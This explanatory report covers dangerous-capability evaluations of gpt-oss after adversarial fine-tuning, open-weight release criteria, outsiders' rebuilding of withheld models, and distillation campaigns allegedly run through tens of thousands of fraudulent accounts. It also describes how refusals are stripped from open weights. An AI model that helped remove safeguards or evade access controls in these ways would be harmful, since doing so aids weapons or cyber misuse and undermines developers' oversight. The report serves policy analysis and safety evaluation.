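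They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To measure marginal risk, they also ran the biology tests on three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

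| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long answers about making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
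| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and more hacking practice did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

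OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. This was convincing for cybersecurity, but the margin was thinner in biology, because the model matched o3 on the outside tests and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

OpenAI's marginal-risk claim was that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI cited their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. This is a small, real example of the baseline problem, because the same model looked safer to release once two rivals had released theirs a few weeks earlier.

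Daniel Kang, METR (which evaluates AI models) and SecureBio (which works on biological risks) reviewed OpenAI's method, using a draft and some unpublished details. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. One change was to add a troubleshooting test that models could not have seen in training. This appears to be the test of unpublished procedures in the table, on which gpt-oss clearly beat its open rivals. If so, the test least likely to be affected by prior exposure gave the weakest support for OpenAI's claim about marginal risk.

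METR (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider external reviewers' recommendations only if these concerned catastrophic risk, improved the testing and were feasible within 14 business days. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, complain that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. This overlooks the reviewers but is right about authority, since they could advise OpenAI but not stop the release.

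Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible with three rival models as released, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. But the test also understated the danger, because the training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and attackers could build better supporting tools around the model. Training methods will also improve while the weights remain public. The result is therefore a good estimate of what a capable attacker could have done with gpt-oss in mid-2025, but a poor guide to what one could do several years later.

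### What other developers published

Few developers of open-weight models have published evaluations comparable to those for gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing any. Those companies may have done private tests that satisfied them, but outsiders could not verify this.

Many large developers now publish safety policies that specify which model abilities would trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. Zhang surveyed the twelve frontier developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. The group included Meta but not Z.AI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, although Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 in January and reported leading results on web research tests.

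Meta's policy, dated 8 April 2026, distinguishes between small groups with low or moderate skills and well-resourced groups of experts. For cybersecurity, it refers to completing work that would take a team of human experts a month or more, at much lower cost or in less time. This threshold is more specific than most, but a threshold is useful to outsiders only if the developer reports how its models score against it. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, under the policy Meta had at the time.

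Z.AI changed its practice most visibly during 2026. SaferAI, a French non-profit, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks in its evaluation. This result is less damning for an open-weight model than it would be for a hosted one, because skilled users can remove an open-weight model's refusals and share the altered copy. The absence of refusals saves attackers that step, which mostly helps people with little skill in the first days after a release. Estimating GLM-5.2's marginal risk would also require knowing how well it performed the tasks and how much better it was than the open models already available.

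Z.AI released its later model GLM-5.3 in steps, citing dual-use risks. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Z.AI kept all the weights private during the early steps, so it could still have cancelled the release. Tse and colleagues don't say what result would have led it to cancel. Z.AI co-wrote their framework, so this is the company's own account.

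Developers also disagree about whom they are guarding against. Zhang found that Magic, a small American company, described a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing, while Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors". Some policies, including Nvidia's, described no attacker. Two companies can therefore run similar tests and reach opposite decisions because they have different attackers in mind.

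The lack of a common standard makes even obvious comparisons difficult. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general measure of ability. This shows how differently the two companies treated strong models, but it doesn't show that R1 was more dangerous, because a general score may be a poor measure of how much a model could help someone develop weapons.

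### Proposed criteria, applied to gpt-oss

Several groups have proposed criteria for deciding whether to release a model. gpt-oss-120b is a good test case because OpenAI published so much about it. None of the groups judged its release, so the decisions below are inferences from their criteria.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can fully release a green model openly, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should suspend the release of a red one. To choose a zone, the developer considers what the model could do after hostile retraining, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope. Because the developer loses control of open weights, the threshold for treating an ability as dangerous should be lower for an open model than for a closed one.

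Under Tse and colleagues' criteria, gpt-oss would have been green in cybersecurity, since its retrained version was weaker than o3 and failed every simulated network. It was probably yellow in biology, because the retrained version came close to a closed model that was not far below High, and Tse and colleagues want open-weight models to be further below High than that. In that case, OpenAI would have given vetted biologists access first and published the weights later if nothing alarming emerged. But Tse and colleagues don't say how much further below High a model should be, so another developer could apply the same criteria and call gpt-oss green.

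Özcan and colleagues want common standards for the evidence, with government AI safety institutes leading the work on thresholds and test methods. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded the agreed threshold but was still useful to science, its developer would let only verified researchers download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to their data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model is a reason to prefer the closed environment.

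Since gpt-oss scored below High, an open release would most likely have been allowed, but only after an independent body had confirmed the result. No such body had an agreed threshold in August 2025, so OpenAI would have had to wait or release the model only to verified researchers.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers make a "go/no-go" decision at each major stage of investment, not only at the end. The developer should set limits on unacceptable risk, test the model adversarially, and record which safeguards it considered and why it chose the ones it did. OpenAI did much of this. It defined its High threshold in April 2025, four months before the release, and published its tests and reasons. By these criteria the decision would have been "go". The weakness of this approach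 is that developers set their own limits, so a company with lax limits could follow the same process and release almost anything.

Zhang leaves the acceptable level of risk to others, so his proposal would not have produced a decision. Before running any tests, developers would describe the attacker using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Money, for example, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

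A profile of this kind would have shown how worrying OpenAI's hacking result was, which depends on the attacker. Wallace and colleagues observe that a well-funded team searching publicly available code on its own machines may be able to afford 367 tries. An intruder on a live network who needed that many would probably get caught.

In biology, Zhang's method would have exposed a gap between OpenAI's test and its limit. The test simulated a rich and technically expert attacker, but the definition of High concerns what a novice could do. Wallace and colleagues admit that a novice probably could not have assembled their training data. The test is therefore relevant to the limit only if an expert team retrains the model and then publishes it for novices to download. Tse and colleagues think this is a realistic danger, and it would need two profiles, one for the team and one for the novice. OpenAI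 tested what the team could do by retraining the model. To test what the novice could do, it relied on written tests and had no trial in which novices tried to do laboratory work with the model's help.

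## Rebuilding a withheld model from its description

A developer that withholds a model's weights usually still publishes a paper about how it made them. Outsiders can follow the paper, guess at what it leaves out, and train their own weights. Two student projects tried this with GPT-2 in 2019. Both produced a model of the right size, but only one of the models performed well.

### How two students built OpenGPT-2

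The successful model was OpenGPT-2, from Brown University. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no earlier experience of language modelling replicated many of GPT-2's results.

The Brown team could start from what OpenAI had published. OpenAI's paper described the architecture and the source of the training text, which was web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI had also released GPT-2's smaller versions and the tokenizer. But it had withheld the training text and the training code, and its paper gave very little detail about how it had cleaned the text. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with questions about the model and its evaluation, without success.

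The students worked through six steps:

1. They took a public archive of Reddit posts and extracted every link with more than three upvotes. The votes are a cheap sign that somebody found the page worth reading.
2. They discarded links to videos, PDFs and style files, extracted the text from the remaining pages, and kept only the English. They also removed Wikipedia, because many benchmarks draw on it.
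3. They removed near-duplicates. To do this they broke each document into short overlapping sequences and measured how many of these it shared with other documents. They used locality-sensitive hashing, a shortcut that groups similar documents without comparing every possible pair, and removed documents with a similarity above 0.5.
4. They dropped documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent, and ran the rest through OpenAI's tokenizer.
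5. They adapted the code of the fake-news model GROVER so that it trained on GPT-2's task of predicting the next token. GROVER had learned from a similarly large collection of text, so they could keep most of its code and settings.
6. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch.

The fifth step, using GROVER's code, probably saved the people rebuilding the model the most trouble, because the code filled most of the gaps in OpenAI's account of the training.

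Gokaslan and colleagues estimate that the cloud computing for training would have cost a paying customer about $50,000. Google supplied the computing through a research programme, so the students didn't have to pay for it. The estimate excludes their labour. They add that slower training methods would have been considerably cheaper.

The students later learned that one of their guesses, about document length, was wrong. OpenAI published a sample of 260,000 documents from its training text, all between 40 and 1,024 tokens long, but the students had set a higher minimum and no maximum. They had already assembled their collection by then, so they trained their model on somewhat different text. They released the collection as OpenWebText, and other people who rebuild GPT-2 still use it.

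### Comparing the copy with the original

The usual way to compare two language models of this kind is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on:

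perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

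The comparison is fair only if both models read the same text, prepared in the same way, and neither has seen it in training.

Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. This result deserves a little caution because they measured it themselves and never managed to confirm the evaluation procedure with OpenAI. Gwern, who was not part of the group, thought in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* that their model also wrote good samples, "if perhaps not quite as good" as those from OpenAI's.

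### Leahy's model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had made his attempt a few months earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, published under the name ConnorJL, he said he had never used a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) or Google's specialised AI chips before the project. He reported spending about 200 hours on it and paid €600 to €800 for cloud services. The same Google programme lent him the chips for the main run, which took about a week on a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used.

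Leahy had to fill the same gaps as the Brown students, and he filled more of them by guesswork.

| What outsiders lacked | The Brown students | Leahy |
|---|---|---|
| The training text | Collected their own from Reddit links | Collected his own, from newer links than OpenAI's |
| The rules for cleaning it | Removed near-duplicates and anything under 128 tokens | Removed texts under about 20 tokens |
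| The training code and settings | Reused GROVER's, with few changes | Followed the paper closely and guessed the rest |

He was unsure how OpenAI had varied the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, or how it had used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The paper didn't explain how OpenAI fed documents into the model, so he assumed that it joined them end to end with a marker in between. He also decided, on his own initiative, to favour longer texts 70% of the time. He couldn't fit the model into memory with Adam, the method he believed OpenAI had used to update the weights, so he switched to Adafactor, which needs less memory.

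Leahy at first believed he had matched GPT-2. In a later *Addendum* he admitted that he had let training and test data mix, had used metrics whose mathematics he didn't understand, and had produced his published samples from a half-trained version. Because his hardware and code were close to OpenAI's, he had assumed the result would be too. OpenAI then helped him measure the model properly. The table gives the perplexities from that comparison, with the figures for the smallest GPT-2 from OpenAI's original paper underneath.

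| Model | WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Penn Treebank (newspaper text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| Leahy's model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |
| OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |

Leahy's model was more than ten times the size of the smallest GPT-2 but did worse than it on all three tests. It trailed the full GPT-2 most on LAMBADA, where a model has to use a whole passage to predict its final word. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He thought he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he stopped there and decided not to publish the model.

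He blamed differences in his training setup and settings but didn't isolate which were responsible. Computing power clearly wasn't the problem. The most obvious difference between the projects is that the Brown students started from GROVER's working code.

### Three grades of reproduction

OpenAI's report on the release, by Solaiman and colleagues, says that students in Munich and at Brown "replicated GPT-2". But that word covers both a good copy and a model worse than one anybody could download, so distinguishing three grades of replication is more useful.

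- Same design. The copy has the original's architecture and size, and its builders followed the published training method as closely as they could. Leahy's model reached this grade.
- Same benchmark results. The copy scores about as well as the original on a stated set of tests. OpenGPT-2 roughly reached this grade, according to its builders.
- Same dangerous capability. The copy can do the harmful thing that made the developer withhold the original, and about as well.

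GPT-2's dangerous capability was writing fake news and other deceptive text that readers would believe. Testing for it requires showing the output to readers, as Kreps and McCain did with OpenAI's models. The Brown team published no such test of OpenGPT-2. They did print a long sample of its output, an argument against recycling that is fluent from one sentence to the next but keeps contradicting itself and ends by urging people to recycle more. OpenGPT-2 probably had most of GPT-2's ability to deceive, but this is an inference from their similar perplexities and from Cornell's finding of only small differences in credibility between the two largest GPT-2 models.

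The grades don't have to be reached in order. A group might match the original model's benchmark results with a completely different design, and a criminal needs only the dangerous capability, regardless of the other scores.

Whether a rebuilt model matches the original can depend on the benchmark. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (July 2025), suzyahyah rebuilt the smallest GPT-2 on rented machines, using OpenWebText. The copy matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, but not on LAMBADA or WikiText perplexity. It would have counted as a full success if HellaSwag had been the only test. suzyahyah could also compare the copy against OpenAI's trained weights, which outsiders don't have while a model is still withheld.

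### GPT-3, AlphaFold 3 and o1

Groups have since rebuilt or matched much stronger models. Three of the best-known cases differ mainly in how much the original developer had disclosed.

| Original | What the developer withheld | What was public | Open counterpart and delay | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Weights, training text, training code | A detailed paper, including the sizes and the mix of data | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022), two years | About level on average across standard language tests |
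| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, May 2024) | Weights and code, for the first six months | A paper with pseudocode; most of the training data | Chai-1 (September 2024), four months; Boltz-1 (November 2024), six months | Similar accuracy on published tests |
| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | Weights, training method, the model's full reasoning | Test scores and an outline of the approach | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), four months | Level in mathematics, a little behind on science questions |

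The main obstacle to rebuilding GPT-3 was its size. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent. The group first assembled the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, to replace OpenAI's training data. It then released models with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, 6 billion in June 2021 and 20 billion in February 2022. The 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. But the full GPT-3 was almost thirty times larger, and EleutherAI never had the computing power to match it.

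Meta trained OPT-175B, its rebuild of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 of Nvidia's best chips at the time. Its engineers recorded constant trouble in a logbook that Meta later published, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. OpenAI's paper contained nothing that would have prepared Meta for this, so a good description of a large model still leaves a lot of engineering to do. Meta gave the full weights only to researchers who applied for them and let the public download only the smaller versions, so the full-size rebuild was nearly as hard for ordinary users to get as the original.

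AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind at first offered it only through a website that limited the number of daily predictions and barred commercial use. Many scientists protested that *Nature* had published the paper without the code. A sister company of Google DeepMind was using the model to develop drugs, so the motive for restricting access seems to have been at least partly commercial.

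Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 was much quicker than rebuilding GPT-3, largely because the training data came mostly from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. The company Chai Discovery reported that its model placed drug-like molecules correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights. Within a week, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, which was more open than AlphaFold 3 because it included the training code and had a licence that allowed commercial use.

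OpenAI disclosed the least about o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company said it taught the model to reason by reinforcement learning and that scores improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. It showed a few examples of the reasoning but hid the rest from users.

DeepSeek therefore had no published method to follow. It trained a language model it had already built by giving it problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarding correct answers. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics competition, where o1 scored 79.2%, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, where o1 scored 75.7%. DeepSeek published both the weights and the method. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had also used distillation. If it did, R1 is a weaker example of independent work. R1 matched many of o1's benchmark results,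 but nobody outside OpenAI can say how similar the designs are.

OpenAI's short announcement may have helped its rivals more than it appeared to. A competent laboratory can decide where to spend its money once it knows that reinforcement learning works on reasoning and that it keeps working with more computing power. A developer can reveal this by publishing its scores and naming the general approach, even if it keeps every technical detail secret.

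The rebuilt models' developers ran most of these comparisons themselves. The tests covered general or scientific ability, and none of those in the table measured a dangerous capability. The results are good evidence that outsiders can match a withheld model's general performance, but weaker evidence that they can match it at a specific task such as breaking into a network.

### What a GPT-2 costs now

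Retraining a model gets cheaper every year. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, maintains a free program called nanochat that trains a small chatbot from scratch. His *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* estimates that OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. On 29 January 2026 he beat GPT-2's score in about three hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost $73 at $24 an hour. He calculated that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 every year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

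The cost kept falling. By early March, after a switch to better training text, the run took about two hours. nanochat's documentation gives the cost as $48, or around $15 on spare machines that the owner can reclaim at any time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text from October, still gives the $48 figure. But according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the record had dropped to 1.80 hours on 9 March, which at the same hourly price is about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

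Karpathy credits better chips, software, training methods and data. The figures cover only the final, successful run, not the many failed experiments that led to it.

The goal of these runs is to match GPT-2's benchmark results, with a target score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. Nanochat uses a newer architecture and different training text rather than copying GPT-2's design. The score also varies by chance. When Karpathy repeated one record-setting run seven times, the average was just above the target, but three runs fell short.

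There is little reason to retrain GPT-2 for misuse today, because far better models are free to download. But the drop in its price suggests how the cost of copying stronger models might fall. If the cost of training a $100 million model fell at the same rate, a copy would cost about $1 million after five years.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rate carries over. METR (2026) studied a related contest to train the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible, in which 36 people had set 77 records in under two years. It warned that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. The records also include only the ideas that worked.

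*Puro-2B* (2026) provides some evidence from a slightly larger model. It describes a small laboratory's attempt to match Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024, using Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card sold to gamers. The training took about 22,500 hours of card time and, according to the paper's title, cost no more than $5,090. The model is still tiny compared with those that developers now withhold.

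Reproducing a model may also be starting to take less human work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave AI agents the training script behind one GPT-2 speed record, plus hints, and asked them to reproduce the improvement that led to the next record. Agents in 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. But an AI system found all the improvements behind nanochat's record of 9 March 2026 by running its own experiments on a smaller model, and the improvements carried over easily to the full-sized one.

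### OpenMythos

Kye Gomez's OpenMythos project was online by 18 April 2026, eleven days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Gomez had almost nothing to work from because Anthropic had not published the withheld model's architecture. The project's page describes it as a theoretical reconstruction based on public research and speculation, with no connection to Anthropic, though its name suggests an open version of the model.

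Gomez guessed that Claude Mythos is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes its input once through a long stack of layers, each with its own weights. In OpenMythos, a few layers run once at the start and a few at the end, while a block in the middle runs many times, taking its own output as its next input. This lets a model do more calculation without storing more weights. At each loop t, the block updates the model's internal state h:

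h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + Transformer(h(t), e)

Here e is the encoded input, and A and B are learned. The model adds e again at every loop so that it doesn't drift away from the question. A could enlarge the state a little at each loop until the numbers become useless. OpenMythos prevents this with a published technique that keeps A's scaling factor below 1.

The code does run. *Architecture Verified Mythology Intact*, a blog post, describes tests of the one-billion-parameter version on a home computer. The state settled at a steady size under the normal constraint, and roughly doubled at each loop when the tester forced the factor up to 2. A model set up for 16 loops crashed when run for more, a limit that the project's description doesn't mention, although it presents extra loops as the way to solve harder problems. The tester concluded that none of this revealed anything about Claude Mythos.

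OpenMythos reproduces nothing dangerous because it has no trained weights. Installing it creates a network filled with random numbers, which produces random tokens. The whole project took up 28 kilobytes around the time it appeared, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Trained weights for even its smallest version would take up about two gigabytes.

It doesn't reach the lowest grade of reproduction either, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the design is the same. Gomez often sounds surer in the description than in its disclaimer. For example, Gomez writes that Mythos "almost certainly" has a particular mechanism for deciding when to stop looping, but cites only general research on such mechanisms.

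Even if the guess is right in every detail, a builder would still need Anthropic's training data, its later training on difficult tasks, and a great deal of computing power. OpenMythos includes a script for training a model with three billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. That is a tenth of the text OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and there is no reason to expect the resulting model to find flaws in a browser. The package also includes a setting for a trillion parameters, but it only lists the network's dimensions, and somebody would still have to pay to train it.

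## Copying a withheld model through its outputs

People who rebuild a model from its description have to guess at whatever the developer left out. If the developer sells access to the model, they can also use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so it mainly threatens models that a developer hosts and sells. Anthropic's Mythos models, which only approved organisations can use, are much harder to copy this way than its public models.

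### How distillation works

The copier collects a large set of questions or tasks, sends them to the teacher and stores the responses. The copier then discards the bad responses and trains the student to predict the rest token by token.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in 2015. In their version the copier can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to them. At each position in the text, a standard loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

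loss = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when p and q are identical.

Customers of a hosted model usually see only the token it chose, c. The loss then shrinks to the one used in ordinary language-model training:

loss = −log q(c)

Suppose a teacher model completing a line of code gives 60% probability to one function name, 30% to another and 10% to a third. A student model trained on the probabilities gets all three numbers from a single example. If it is trained only on the text, each example contains one name, and the student needs many samples to learn that the second was also reasonable. If the teacher picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, both kinds of training push the student toward the same result on average. Hiding the probabilities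 therefore makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, prefers to call text-only distillation "synthetic data". He considers it perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving a model, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

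Besides answers, copiers especially want to collect reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before answering. They can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### What the student learns

Early copies were less capable than they seemed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, the copies did little or no better than the models they were built from, and training on more of ChatGPT's answers hardly helped. The copies reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which impressed raters who didn't check the facts.

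Reasoning traces produced much better results in 2025. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. DeepSeek's R1 paper reported a more informative comparison between two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model. One copy scored 47.0% on that competition after reinforcement learning alone, and the other scored 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

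A reasoning trace shows the student model how to break up a problem and catch a mistake, which an answer alone does not. The student models of 2025 were also far stronger before this training than earlier ones, so they may partly have learned from the traces to use knowledge they already had.

Copying a model through its outputs still has considerable limits. Lambert notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires the student's own attempts, which another model's can't replace, and generating them takes up most of the computing. But a student can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and gives much of the credit to distillation from Opus.

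Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. This is plausible, since a copier can delete refusals from the training data, and training on a hosted model's text doesn't reproduce the classifiers around it. But the safeguards also limit what a copier can collect. If Claude refuses to write an exploit, the copier has no exploit to train on, although Claude's ordinary programming help may still make the student model better at hacking.

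### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

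Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, which it based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while it was still going on. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

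The alleged volumes then grew. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter to two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic included distillation in a wider report on abuse of its models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven accused developers, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, and gives most of the September figures below.

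| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. Infobae reports about 300,000 such questions in ten days. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. If so, the companies sent their customers' questions to an American competitor. Anthropic says some of the exchanges contained sensitive information.

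All these numbers come from Anthropic, which holds the logs, competes with the accused companies and used its February post to argue for export controls. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The June letter attributed almost 25,000 accounts to the Alibaba campaign, while the September report counted just over 3,500 accounts but far more exchanges than the letter did. The letter and the report may describe different operations.

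Others have made similar accusations. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a February memo to Congress (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*) and about Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies (listed in Exame, 2026, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*). These accusations make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaigns, but they are much weaker evidence of the campaigns' size, because the agencies may have relied partly on the accusing companies' own evidence.

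### The replies

The accused companies have said little. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run *Global Times* by 25 June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters in October.

In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build its new model, Kimi K3. US officials said that Moonshot had covertly distilled models including Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied publicly that Fable became publicly available on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Xian alongside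 experts who said that the officials had offered no evidence and that a model's outputs are not copyrighted.

Xian's argument makes it hard to believe that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs, even though Fable had also been available for three days in June. But it doesn't apply to Anthropic's older Opus models, which allegedly answered most of the questions that Moonshot forwarded.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied the practice while also calling it widespread. The ministry responded similarly to the September advisory and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026,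 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the accusation of using false accounts to get around a seller's terms.

### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Lambert was more sceptical in February. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or about 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. A comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, so he accepted that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he doubted that it was crucial to the Chinese developers' results.

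The September figures weaken part of that case. DeepSeek's alleged total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the total Lambert dismissed. The four September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, or roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens if exchanges were as long as he assumed, though they may have been much shorter. But his point about reinforcement learning holds at any volume. The Chinese developers' published research shows that they are good at it, and they had to do that training themselves.

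Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the most important case for dual-use models. US government testers rated it the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. According to the House committees, an American developer found that it could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.AI extracted cyber abilities from leading American models to develop it.

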